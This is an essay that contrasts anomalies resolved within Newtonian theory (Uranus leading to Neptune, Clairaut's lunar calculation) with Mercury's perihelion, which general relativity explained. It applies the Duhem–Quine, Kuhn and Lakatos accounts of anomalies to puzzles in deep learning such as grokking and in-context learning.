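# Anomalies explained within an existing theory and anomalies that needed a new one: Uranus, Mercury and the puzzles of deep learning

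## The question and the terms it needs

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what an accepted theory and its supporting assumptions predict. Many anomalies are resolved when someone finds a missing fact or a mistake in the calculation, but a few are resolved only when a new theory replaces the old one. The usual illustration is the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who used the same method on two planets and succeeded with one. In 1846 he used the irregular motion of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's motion did not fit Isaac Newton's theory of gravity either, and he again proposed unseen matter, this time near the Sun. Nobody ever confirmed that this matter, or the hypothetical planet named Vulcan, existed. Albert Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's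 theory, explained Mercury's motion in 1915.

Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, also has puzzles. Existing theory may explain them once people fill in the right facts and do the calculations properly, or they may need a new theory, as Mercury's orbit did.

Le Verrier described his method in 1847, in a plan to recalculate the motions of all the planets. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Urbain Jean Joseph Leverrier* (2008), he meant to reconcile theory and observation where he could and otherwise to "declare with certainty that there exist still unknown causes of perturbations". A perturbation is a disturbance that shifts a planet off the path it would follow around the Sun alone. The plan did not allow for the law of gravity being wrong. Le Verrier had never doubted the law in the case of Uranus either, as Krajnović (2016) points out in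 *The contrivance of Neptune*, and in that case he was right. It is hard to fault him for being no more open-minded about Mercury. The philosopher Donald Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, describes the two anomalies as very similar at first sight, and a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the law is wrong or an unknown cause is at work.

### What a failed prediction refutes

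An astronomer can't derive the position of Uranus from the law of gravity alone. The law gives the strength of the pull between two bodies of known mass at a known distance. To predict a planet's position, the astronomer also has to specify how many bodies there are, how heavy they are, where they started, and whether anything other than gravity acts on them. These claims, which the prediction needs but the theory doesn't contain, are called auxiliary assumptions. Gillies's examples for the solar system include the assumptions that only gravitational forces act on the planets and that the Sun is far more massive than any of them. The astronomer then has to calculate the position, and for three or more bodies pulling on each other, the calculation is nearly always an approximation.

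In two lines:

> law + auxiliary assumptions + calculation → predicted observation
>
> the prediction fails → at least one error somewhere in (law, assumptions, calculation)

Logic alone establishes nothing beyond the second line. The failure refutes the combination, but we can keep any one part of it by changing another.

This point comes from the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel, but a doctor can't dissect the patient and has to guess where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body.

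One of his examples concerns polarized light, which physicists of the time pictured as a vibration in a medium. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration runs parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands. He ran the experiment, saw no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average energy of the medium's motion. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim could be rescued by replacing this assumption, because the claim fits the experiment if brightness instead measures the energy stored in the deformed medium.

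Gillies doubts that the thesis covers every hypothesis in physics. His counterexample is Johannes Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. If enough plotted positions of a planet don't lie on such an ellipse, the law is false. Newton's laws, by contrast, describe forces, so an unexpected motion can always be due to a force that nobody has noticed yet.

Duhem thought the difficulty was special to physics, and that a physiologist could test a claim about nerves more or less directly. Later philosophers mostly disagreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from genetics, where testing what one gene does requires assuming a great deal about what genes are and what the other genes are doing. If that is right, there is no obvious reason to exempt deep learning.

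Duhem thought scientists decide by "good sense", a trained judgment that logic can't supply. His example was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had long defended the theory that light consists of particles. That theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite, Biot gave up the theory. He could have altered some other assumption instead, but Duhem thought that would have been unreasonable. Good sense is a fair description of how scientists decide, but it isn't much use as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this complaint using Le Verrier's two planets, since proposing an unseen body was good sense both times.

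### Three places a fault can lie

An error can lie in an auxiliary assumption, the calculation, or the law. The discussion of planets and neural networks depends on telling these apart, which can be hard. In one eighteenth-century dispute, serious mathematicians proposed all three.

The dispute was about the Moon's apogee, the point of its orbit farthest from Earth. The apogee travels around Earth about once every nine years, and Newton had accounted for only half of that motion. Bodenmann (2010) recounts in *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* that Alexis Clairaut redid the calculation repeatedly and kept getting a period of eighteen years. In November 1747 he told the Paris Academy of Sciences that the law of gravity needed correcting, and proposed an extra term that would matter at the Moon's distance from Earth and almost vanish at the Sun's. Leonhard Euler agreed that Newton's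 law seemed to fail for the Moon, but objected that the new term would give the wrong orbit for Mercury. Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested a magnetic force on the Moon, which would have kept the law and changed an assumption.

In May 1749 Clairaut announced that Newton's law gave the right answer after all. The error was in his calculation, because he had left some small terms out of his approximation that turned out to be important. Although the prediction had been off by a factor of two, the theory needed no change.

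Euler concluded from the episode that when calculation and observation disagree, astronomers should suspect their own arithmetic before Newton's law. He wrote this in a 1752 essay, which the philosopher George Smith quotes in *Closing the Loop*. It was good advice for more than a century. Jupiter and Saturn, for instance, kept drifting from their predicted places until Pierre-Simon Laplace found the reason in 1785. The two planets disturb each other in a cycle of nearly 900 years, which shifts Saturn by up to twice the apparent width of the Moon. Laplace explained this without a new planet, by carrying the approximation far enough to show the effects of the orbits' shapes, which astronomers already knew. Smith considers this kind of success far more typical than the discovery of Neptune, which he calls the only planet in the solar system discovered from such a discrepancy.

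Discussions of Le Verrier tend to offer only two options, which makes it easy to overlook the calculation as a possible source of error. Lahav and Massimi (2014), in *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence*, for example, sort puzzles from the history of physics by whether the answer was a "new entity", such as Neptune, or a "new theory", such as general relativity. These categories fit their cases but leave out Clairaut's Moon, where the answer was a better calculation. The omission matters in a field like deep learning, where much of the theory consists of approximations. An anomaly counts here as resolved within the theory if someone explains it by changing an auxiliary assumption or improving a calculation, without changing the basic laws. Faulty observations count as faulty assumptions, because every test assumes that the instruments and records are sound.

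Smith argues that a discrepancy by itself was never evidence against Newton's law of gravity. In the two centuries after Newton published, the calculated positions rarely all agreed with the observations, and astronomers used the discrepancies to find out what else was acting on the planets. On his account, failure to find any physical source for a discrepancy would count against the law. The source also has to be "robust", meaning that it has some other effect that people can check. Neptune easily met this requirement because astronomers could see it through a telescope and it also disturbed Saturn. The requirement stops people from rescuing a law by inventing an invisible planet, but it sets no time limit on the search, so someone who believes in the law can always ask for more time.

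### The deep learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and it passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The last layer gives the answer, such as "cat" for a photograph or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next word. A network with many layers is called "deep".

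The weights usually start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss. Gradient descent is the standard way of reducing that number. For each weight, the program works out how the loss would change if the weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

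> new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

It does this for all the weights at once and repeats it many thousands of times. No person chooses the final values.

Training error is the share of the training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the same measure on examples that the researchers kept out of training. A network that had merely stored a thousand photographs with their labels would have a training error of zero but be no use on new photographs. Generalization is how well a trained model does on data outside its training set, so low test error is the usual sign of good generalization.

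Predictions about generalization have the same structure as predictions about Uranus. They combine a general principle, assumptions (for example, that the test photographs come from the same source as the training ones) and a calculation that is usually approximate. When a network does much better or worse than expected, any of these could be responsible.

Two phenomena will serve as test cases. In grokking, a network's training error falls to zero early, but its error on unseen data stays high through much more training and then suddenly drops. In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, if a user types a few English words, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English word, the model continues with the French, even though gradient descent ended before the user typed anything.

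Both are surprising, but it is less clear whether they are anomalies in the sense defined above, because an anomaly requires an accepted theory that led people to expect something else.

### Two senses of "new framework"

A framework is the set of basic laws and concepts a field reasons with, as opposed to the particular facts people apply them to. The claim that a field needs a new framework can mean two different things.

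In the weak sense, people keep the existing laws and add new concepts. For example, nineteenth-century physicists assumed that gas molecules obeyed Newton's laws of motion, but nobody could follow trillions of molecules one at a time, so they reasoned with temperature, pressure and averages over enormous numbers of collisions. These concepts were new and hard to find, but they didn't contradict Newton's laws. In the strong sense, new laws replace the old ones, as general relativity replaced Newton's law of gravity.

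One way to tell the senses apart is to ask whether someone with unlimited computing power could have predicted the observations from the old laws. They could in principle have predicted the gas's behavior, molecule by molecule, but they could not have derived Mercury's orbit from Newton's law and the bodies that actually exist.

This test gives an odd result for deep learning. People wrote the rules that a network follows, and running the program calculates exactly what those rules imply. Unless there is a bug, no behavior of a network could show that the rules are false. It could only show that a theory people use to predict the behavior without running the program is false. One such theory is classical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. So a claim that deep learning needs new laws, in the strong sense, depends heavily on what the speaker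 counts as the old ones.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) shows how easily the two senses are confused. The paper argues that a theory is already emerging, a "mechanics" of the learning process, and likens it to classical, continuum, statistical and quantum mechanics. Continuum mechanics treats water as a smooth substance without changing the laws for its parts, and statistical mechanics is the physics of gases just described. Quantum mechanics, however, replaced earlier laws. A mechanics of learning would presumably build on gradient descent without changing it, which makes it a new theory only in the weak sense. A researcher could expect such a theory and still deny that deep learning has an anomaly like Mercury's, which required new fundamental laws.

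## Uranus and Mercury: how each anomaly was found and explained

### Uranus leaves its tables

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers then calculated where it had been in earlier years, searched old star catalogs, and found that observers had recorded it between 1690 and 1771 but mistaken it for a star. These records were useful because Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun, so new observations would not cover a full orbit until 1865. In 1821 the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting the planet's positions. He could not find an orbit that fitted both the old and the modern observations, so he used only the modern ones. Within a few years, Uranus was departing from the new tables too.

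By the mid-1840s the error was about two arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 31 arcminutes across, so Uranus was about a fifteenth of the Moon's width from its predicted position. Nobody would notice this with the naked eye, but observatories could measure a planet's position to within a few arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute), so by their standards the error was very large.

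People suggested many explanations for Uranus's anomaly. The planet might be losing speed to the ether, a thin medium that supposedly filled space. It might have a large unseen moon, a comet might have disturbed it, or there might be another planet farther out. Some people suspected Newton's law itself, which nobody had been able to test so far from the Sun. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes Le Verrier's complaint that everyone was following "the inclination of their imagination" without offering any support.

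Le Verrier took up the problem in the summer of 1845, at the urging of François Arago, the director of the Paris Observatory. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows his work through the published reports of the Paris Academy of Sciences. In a memoir of 10 November 1845, he recalculated how Jupiter and Saturn disturb Uranus, including effects that earlier astronomers had neglected. This noticeably reduced the error, but what remained was still larger than the possible error in the observations. He then reworked the old observations and 262 modern ones. The anomaly persisted, and he turned to unknown causes only then, in a second memoir on 1 June 1846.

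He was willing to change the law of gravity only as a last resort. People had doubted the law before, he pointed out, and closer study had always shown it to be correct. He rejected most of the other suggestions too. A moon would have pulled Uranus back and forth over a short period, and a comet would have disturbed it only once, whereas the error had built up slowly over decades. A resisting ether should have slowed the other planets as well. The remaining possibility was a body that acted on Uranus all the time and changed its motion very gradually, and it had to lie well beyond Uranus.

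### Working backwards to a planet

Le Verrier faced an inverse problem. Astronomers normally calculate how known bodies will move, but he had to find an unknown body from the motion of Uranus. John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge graduate, had been working on the same problem since 1843, and neither man knew of the other.

The task was harder than it sounds, because Bouvard had fitted his orbit for Uranus to observations that already contained the disturbance. The orbit was therefore slightly wrong, by an unknown amount, and part of the unknown planet's effect was hidden in it. Le Verrier and Adams had to correct the orbit of Uranus and find the new planet at the same time. Each observation gave them an equation of this form:

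> observed position − calculated position = effect of the errors in Uranus's assumed orbit + (mass of the new planet × effect of a planet of unit mass)

The last term depends on the new planet's mass, distance and direction, and on the shape of its orbit. The mass is easy to handle because doubling it doubles the effect. The distance enters in a much more complicated way, and both men guessed its value.

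They took their guess from the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule with no physical theory behind it. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives roughly the planets' distances from the Sun in units of the Earth's distance. The rule gives 10.0 for Saturn (actually 9.5), 19.6 for Uranus (actually 19.2) and 38.8 for the next planet. Le Verrier first assumed a planet twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, in the plane of the Earth's orbit. He then asked whether such a planet could produce the errors and, if so, where it was now.

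Even with these simplifications, the calculation was very laborious. It involved a series of 144 terms, according to *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011). Le Verrier's surviving manuscripts for the discovery run to about 1,300 pages, and Laskar reports that they appear to be entirely in Le Verrier's handwriting.

The June memoir gave a first estimate of the direction, which Le Verrier described as a sketch of a theory that was only beginning. On 31 August 1846 he presented a full orbit and a mass. He now let the distance vary, and his best value came down to 36.15 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. With this planet included, the errors for Uranus shrank to a few arcseconds, for the old observations as well as the recent ones. He told observers that the next few weeks were a good time to look, because the planet had been opposite the Sun in the sky on 19 August,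 and that it should appear as a disk about 3.3 arcseconds wide.

Adams had sent results to James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, and to the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, in the autumn of 1845. Adams published nothing, and neither man looked for the planet. Airy changed his mind when he saw how similar Le Verrier's June prediction was to Adams's, and Challis began a search in late July 1846. Challis recorded the planet on 12 August but didn't realize it, because he didn't compare that night's stars with his earlier list until after the discovery.

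Astronomers in France were not very interested. On 18 September Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle looked that night. His student assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, suggested checking the sky against a new star chart, so Galle called out the stars he saw through the telescope while d'Arrest looked for them on the chart. In less than an hour they found one that wasn't on the chart. By the next night it had moved. Neptune's direction as seen from the Sun was 327°24′, 52 arcminutes from Le Verrier's prediction of 326°32′.

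### The right direction and the wrong orbit

Within months, astronomers knew that Neptune's orbit was not the one Le Verrier had published. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory found that the French astronomer Jérôme Lalande had recorded Neptune as a star in May 1795. This half-century-old observation let Walker calculate an accurate orbit, which was nearly circular. William Lassell had also seen Neptune's moon Triton on 10 October 1846. A moon's motion shows how strongly its planet pulls on it, so astronomers could now calculate Neptune's mass without relying on Uranus's motion.

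| | Le Verrier, August 1846 | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the Sun | 326°32′ | 327°24′ |
| Average distance (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.1 |
| Time to orbit the Sun | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had put Neptune 20 percent too far away and given it about twice its true mass. He had also stated that its average distance lay between 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units, and the true value was well outside that range.

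In March 1847, Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet that the calculations had pointed to, and that Galle's discovery "must be regarded as a happy accident". He did not deny that Neptune disturbs Uranus, and he thought that a new calculation with a better distance would account for the errors. But he objected that Le Verrier had solved a different problem, with a nonexistent planet that happened to lie in the same direction as Neptune.

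National pride had a good deal to do with the reaction, which Kent describes. Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked Peirce to suppress the announcement because it was so improbable. Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was more improbable still. Carl Jacobi, a leading German mathematician, called the claim monstrous. Adams thought it rested on a poor understanding of how planets disturb each other. But Carl Friedrich Gauss took the American work seriously, and Airy accepted that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be wrong.

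Le Verrier gave his fullest answer in September 1848 to the French physicist Jacques Babinet, who had made a similar charge and proposed yet another planet to make up the difference. Le Verrier said that Neptune had disturbed Uranus appreciably only between 1812 and 1842, when the two planets were fairly close together. The discrepancies in Uranus's motion could therefore show little more than where Neptune was during those years. They fixed its direction tightly, because no other adjustment could correct for a pull from the wrong direction, but they fixed its distance only loosely. Le Verrier had made his predicted planet both too distant and too heavy, and these two mistakes nearly cancel in their effect on Uranus.

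The distances support his claim. His predicted orbit was elongated, and by his own figures the planet would have been closest to the Sun in about 1826, at 32.3 astronomical units (AU), or 32.3 times the Earth's distance. Neptune was then at about 30.2 AU. His planet was therefore only a little over 2 AU too far out in the years that mattered, although its average distance was wrong by 6 AU.

So Peirce was right about the orbit but wrong to call the discovery an accident. Still, the discovery involved some luck. Uranus happened to overtake Neptune in the early 1820s, when there were good observations of the effect. Adams used much the same method and the same rule for the distance, but he got several different answers, and his last one, in September 1846, was about 12 degrees off. Le Verrier's error of less than one degree was better than the method could reliably achieve.

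Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune relied on a false assumption, the Titius–Bode law, which fails badly for Neptune. It succeeded because the planet's predicted direction in the sky hardly depended on that assumption. This also complicates the usual account of the discovery as a triumph for a theory that lacked only one fact.

### Mercury's extra arcseconds

In Newton's theory, a planet alone with the Sun would follow the same ellipse forever, and its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, would always lie in the same direction. The gravity of the other planets slowly turns the whole ellipse, so the perihelion moves around the Sun. The amount it moves in a century is called the perihelion advance.

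Mercury is hard to observe because it always appears close to the Sun. Occasionally it passes directly in front of the Sun, and an observer with a telescope can time the moment when its black disk touches the Sun's edge. These transits were a severe test of any theory of the planet's motion. The tables for the transit of 1786 were wrong by 53 minutes, and Sheehan and Misch (2016) recount in *A special centennial* that nearly all the astronomers in Paris had left their telescopes by the time it happened.

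Le Verrier had studied Mercury before Uranus, and he returned to it after 1849. He first improved the theory of the Earth's motion, because we observe Mercury from a moving Earth and an error in the Earth's motion can look like an error in Mercury's. He then compared his calculations with 21 transits between 1697 and 1848. The mismatches were too large to blame on the observers, some of whom were among the best of their time. In September 1859 he reported that one change made every transit fit to within a second. He had to add 38 arcseconds per century to the 527 by which the known planets should turn Mercury's perihelion.

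Le Verrier first looked for an ordinary explanation, as he had with Uranus. Venus has no moon, so its mass was uncertain, and making it about a tenth heavier would have accounted for Mercury's unexplained motion. But Venus also slowly changes the tilt of the Earth's axis relative to its orbit, and a heavier Venus would have changed it by more than observers had measured. He concluded that some unknown cause was acting on Mercury.

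Simon Newcomb, the leading American expert on planetary motion, repeated the analysis in 1882 with more transits. He confirmed the anomaly and raised its estimated size to 43 arcseconds. The following table gives later, improved figures that the American astronomer Gerald Clemence published in 1947 and Berche and Medina reproduce.

| Cause | Advance of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) |
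|---|---|
| Venus | 277.86 |
| Jupiter | 153.58 |
| Earth | 90.04 |
| Saturn | 7.30 |
| Mars | 2.54 |
| Uranus | 0.14 |
| Neptune | 0.04 |
| Flattening of the Sun | 0.01 |
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025.65 |
| **Total expected** | **5,557.18** |
| **Observed** | **5,599.74** |
| **Unexplained** | **42.56 ± 0.94** |

By far the largest entry comes from the wobble of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point astronomers measure directions from and so makes every perihelion seem to move. The other planets account for about 532 arcseconds per century of the real motion, or more than nine tenths. The remaining 43 arcseconds per century would take about three million years to turn the orbit once around. But this was about 45 times the uncertainty in Clemence's figures, so careless measurement couldn't explain it.

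### Vulcan

Le Verrier placed his unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit. There had to be enough of it to turn Mercury's orbit, but not enough to tilt that orbit noticeably or to disturb Venus and the Earth. He doubted that it could be a single planet. A planet at a sixth of the Earth's distance from the Sun would have to be about as heavy as Mercury, and he couldn't see why nobody had noticed such a bright object during a total eclipse. He thought a ring of small bodies more likely, and he asked astronomers to watch the Sun for small dark spots moving across it.

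In December 1859 Le Verrier received a letter from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, who said he had seen such a spot on 26 March. Le Verrier visited the doctor unannounced, questioned him closely, and came away convinced. He calculated an orbit for the object and called it Vulcan. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, said he had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same moment and had seen nothing unusual. Lescarbault's planet never appeared again.

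Observers searched for Vulcan at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869 without success. The best-known sighting came during the eclipse of 29 July 1878, when James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, searched the sky beside the Sun from Wyoming. He saw a reddish star that was not on his list, and then another. Lewis Swift, a comet hunter watching from Denver, also reported a strange star, which briefly looked like confirmation. But as both men corrected their measurements, their positions disagreed more, until they seemed to have seen four different planets. Watson had marked positions by hand on cardboard circles in near darkness. His rival Christian Peters argued that he had misplaced two known stars in the constellation Cancer, and most astronomers agreed.

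Watson spent his own money on an underground telescope in Wisconsin, at the bottom of a long sloping tube, so that he could look for Vulcan by day. He died in 1880, before it was ready. His successor finished it but never saw a star through it.

Photography settled the question of whether an unknown planet orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury. The Lick Observatory in California built wide-field cameras and took them to eclipses in 1901, 1905 and 1908. Clouds and dust spoiled much of the first two attempts. In 1908, on an island in the Pacific, the cameras recorded 300 stars, all already known and some far too faint for the naked eye. William Campbell, the observatory's director, declared the search over.

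Lescarbault's object could not have explained the anomaly even if it had been real. Le Verrier had estimated its mass at a seventeenth of Mercury's. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and Anomalous Displacement of Mercury's Perihelion*, added a planet of this mass to a Newtonian computer model of the solar system, in the orbit that would affect Mercury most. This raised the advance of Mercury's perihelion from 532.0 to 533.6 arcseconds per century. To produce the full anomaly of 43 arcseconds per century, Pogossian had to make Vulcan about 1.6 times as massive as Mercury, and a planet that size would be as easy to see as Mercury is.

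### Dust, a flattened Sun and a changed law

A large mass of dust, if spread thinly enough, might escape notice more easily than a planet. The *History of the Royal Astronomical Society* records that in 1876 Adams said "the only way of accounting for" Mercury's motion seemed to be several tiny planets or diffuse matter near the Sun. Adams and Le Verrier, who had both predicted Neptune, thus both expected unseen matter to explain Mercury's motion, as it had explained that of Uranus.

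The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger developed the most detailed version in 1906. He proposed that flattened clouds of particles surround the Sun, and he connected them with the zodiacal light, a faint glow from sunlight scattered by dust between the planets. The explanation was attractive because this dust certainly exists, and Newcomb was satisfied that it could explain the anomaly without changing Newton's law. But Seeliger could choose the clouds' density freely, and nobody had independent evidence for that much matter. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Precession of the perihelion of Mercury* notes that careful searches between the Sun and Mercury did not find the dust the explanation required. In 1915 the astronomer Erwin Freundlich, who worked with Einstein, published a critique of Seeliger's theory.

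Another possible explanation was that the Sun isn't a perfect sphere. It spins, so it should bulge slightly at its equator, and a bulge makes nearby orbits turn. This explanation needs no new body, only a change to the assumed shape of the Sun. But the table above puts the effect at only about a hundredth of an arcsecond per century. To produce all 43 arcseconds, the Sun would have to be about one part in 2,000 wider across its equator than from pole to pole. That is a difference of about one arcsecond as seen from the Earth, and astronomers who measured the Sun's disk found no such difference.

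Asaph Hall, who had discovered the moons of Mars, tried changing the law. In Newton's theory the pull of gravity falls with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. Newton himself had shown that an orbit turns if the exponent is anything other than exactly 2. In 1894 Hall used this result to find the exponent that would suit Mercury. For a nearly circular orbit the rule is simple:

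> advance per orbit = 180° × (exponent − 2) = 648,000 arcseconds × (exponent − 2)

Mercury orbits the Sun about 415 times in a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds per century is about 0.1036 arcseconds per orbit. Dividing by 648,000 gives 0.00000016, so Hall's exponent is 2.00000016.

The formula reproduces Mercury's anomaly exactly because Hall chose the exponent to fit it, so it can only be tested on other orbits. The distance does not appear in the formula, so everything that orbits under gravity should show the same extra 0.1036 arcseconds per orbit. The Moon orbits the Earth more than 1,300 times a century, so its closest point should advance by nearly 140 extra arcseconds in that time. Astronomers knew the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out. Clairaut's extra term in 1747 had the opposite problem, since it would have corrected the prediction for the Moon but spoiled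 the one for Mercury.

### Einstein's calculation

In December 1907, Einstein wrote to a friend that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's motion, but that so far it didn't seem to work. His earlier theory, special relativity, could not explain the motion by itself. It changes the laws of motion for fast objects, and when physicists applied it to Mercury, they got only about 7 arcseconds per century.

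In general relativity, which he completed in November 1915, gravity is not a force in the usual sense. Mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. For a planet going around the Sun, the difference from Newton comes down to one extra term. If *u* is 1 divided by the planet's distance from the Sun, and φ is the angle it has traveled around the Sun, the two theories give:

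> Newton: d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h²
>
> Einstein: d²u/dφ² + u = GM/h² + 3GMu²/c²

Here *G* is Newton's constant of gravity, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, and *h* is a fixed number for each orbit that measures how quickly the planet sweeps around the Sun. The solution of Newton's equation is an ellipse that closes exactly after one full turn. For Mercury the extra term is only about a ten-millionth as large as the one before it, but it means that the planet has to go slightly more than a full turn to get back to its closest point. The excess is:

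> advance per orbit = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* is its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and larger for a longer, thinner orbit. The numbers for Mercury are:

> GM/c² = 1.4766 km
>
> a(1 − e²) = 57.91 million km × (1 − 0.2056²) = 55.46 million km
>
> advance per orbit = 6π × 1.4766 km ÷ 55.46 million km = 0.000000502 radians = 0.1035 arcseconds
>
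> orbits per century = 36,525 days ÷ 87.97 days = 415.2
>
> advance per century = 0.1035 × 415.2 = 43.0 arcseconds

When Einstein presented this result on 18 November 1915, the observed figure was 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. He later said that the discovery had given him heart palpitations.

Einstein did not adjust any constant in his formula to fit Mercury's advance. Astronomers already knew the strength of the Sun's pull from the planets' orbits and the size and shape of Mercury's orbit from observation, and physicists had measured the speed of light. If the formula had given 30 or 60, Einstein could not have adjusted it to match, whereas Hall's formula had a number he could adjust. The two formulas also give different results for other planets. Einstein's advance per orbit is smaller for planets farther from the Sun, while Hall's is the same for every planet. Berche and Medina list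 the measured values below.

| Extra advance (arcseconds per century) | Hall's exponent | Einstein | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
| Venus | 16.9 | 8.6 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 10.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |

The figures for Venus are too uncertain to decide much, but the Earth rules out Hall's exponent fairly clearly.

Mercury may have had some influence on which theory Einstein chose. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe a manuscript of about 50 pages in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried the same calculation in 1913 with a preliminary version of the theory. Their first result was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times the effect of all the planets together, and Einstein wrote next to it that he had checked it independently. They had made the Earth's volume ten times too large, which made the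 Sun's mass ten times too large. Because the formula uses the square of that mass, their result was 100 times too large, and the theory actually gave 18 arcseconds.

Einstein didn't publish his result of 18 arcseconds per century, nor did he give up the theory because of it, and he kept working on it for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since a theory that really predicted 1,800 would have had to be abandoned, whereas one that explained less than half of the anomaly was merely disappointing. By November 1915 he had turned against the theory, and he then listed the 18 as one of his reasons. The new equations changed the factor at the front of the formula from 10 to 24, which raised the result from 18 to 43. Einstein knew which number he was hoping for, but he could not simply have chosen 24 to get it, because the factor followed from equations he had reached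 on other grounds.

In the 1915 paper, Einstein also set aside a discrepancy. Astronomers had reported unexplained advances of 11 arcseconds per century for the Earth and 9 for Mars, but his formula gave 4 and 1. He doubted the measurements, writing that the orbits of these planets are so nearly circular that it is hard to locate their closest point to the Sun. The later figure for the Earth shows that he was right.

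The same paper predicted an effect nobody had yet measured, that light passing close to the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, twice Einstein's earlier figure. British expeditions to Brazil and to Príncipe, off the coast of Africa, confirmed this at the eclipse of May 1919. Decades later, astronomers could test the perihelion formula on a pair of collapsed stars that circle each other closely. Their orbit turns by 4.23 degrees a year, about 35,000 times as fast as Mercury's unexplained motion, and Sheehan and Misch report that this agrees with Einstein's theory.

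General relativity left nearly all of the Newtonian calculation unchanged. The pull of Venus, Jupiter and the other planets turns Mercury's orbit by about 532 arcseconds per century, and astronomers can still calculate this with Newton's law. Berche and Medina found that relativity changes this amount by roughly one part in a hundred million.

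## What Kuhn and Lakatos said an anomaly does to a theory

After Le Verrier reported Mercury's extra motion in 1859, astronomers went on using Newton's theory for another 56 years. They had no better theory of gravity, and Newton's worked almost everywhere else. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos, who wrote the two best-known philosophical accounts of anomalies in the 1960s, both thought that scientists usually behave like this and have good reason to. An observation that contradicts an established theory isn't enough for scientists to abandon it, because they also need a replacement. Kuhn and Lakatos disagreed about what an anomaly does to a theory before a replacement exists.

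### Puzzles, anomalies and crises

Kuhn was an American physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. The central idea of his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the paradigm. A paradigm consists of an achievement so impressive that a whole field agrees to build on it, and the theory, methods, instruments and standards that come with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn* gives Newtonian mechanics as an example.

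Once a field has a paradigm, most of its research is what Kuhn calls normal science. Scientists extend the paradigm to new cases, measure things more precisely and bring predictions closer to observations. Kuhn calls their problems puzzles because, as with a crossword, people assume that a solution exists and the rules are sound. If a scientist can't find the solution, colleagues blame the scientist, not the theory. Bouvard's work on his tables for Uranus was normal science.

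For Kuhn, an anomaly is a result that violates the expectations a paradigm has created. In the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, he argues that the more precise and far-reaching a paradigm is, the more easily it exposes anomalies. Astronomers could notice that Uranus was two arcminutes out of place only because they had a theory that predicted its position more precisely than that.

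Expectations can also hide anomalies. Kuhn describes an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people a series of playing cards, some of them impossible, such as a red six of spades. At first people confidently identified these as ordinary cards. With longer looks they became uneasy, and then most of them saw what was wrong. But even at forty times the exposure they needed to recognize ordinary cards, people misidentified more than a tenth of the trick ones. The astronomers who recorded Uranus as a star before 1781 had made much the same mistake.

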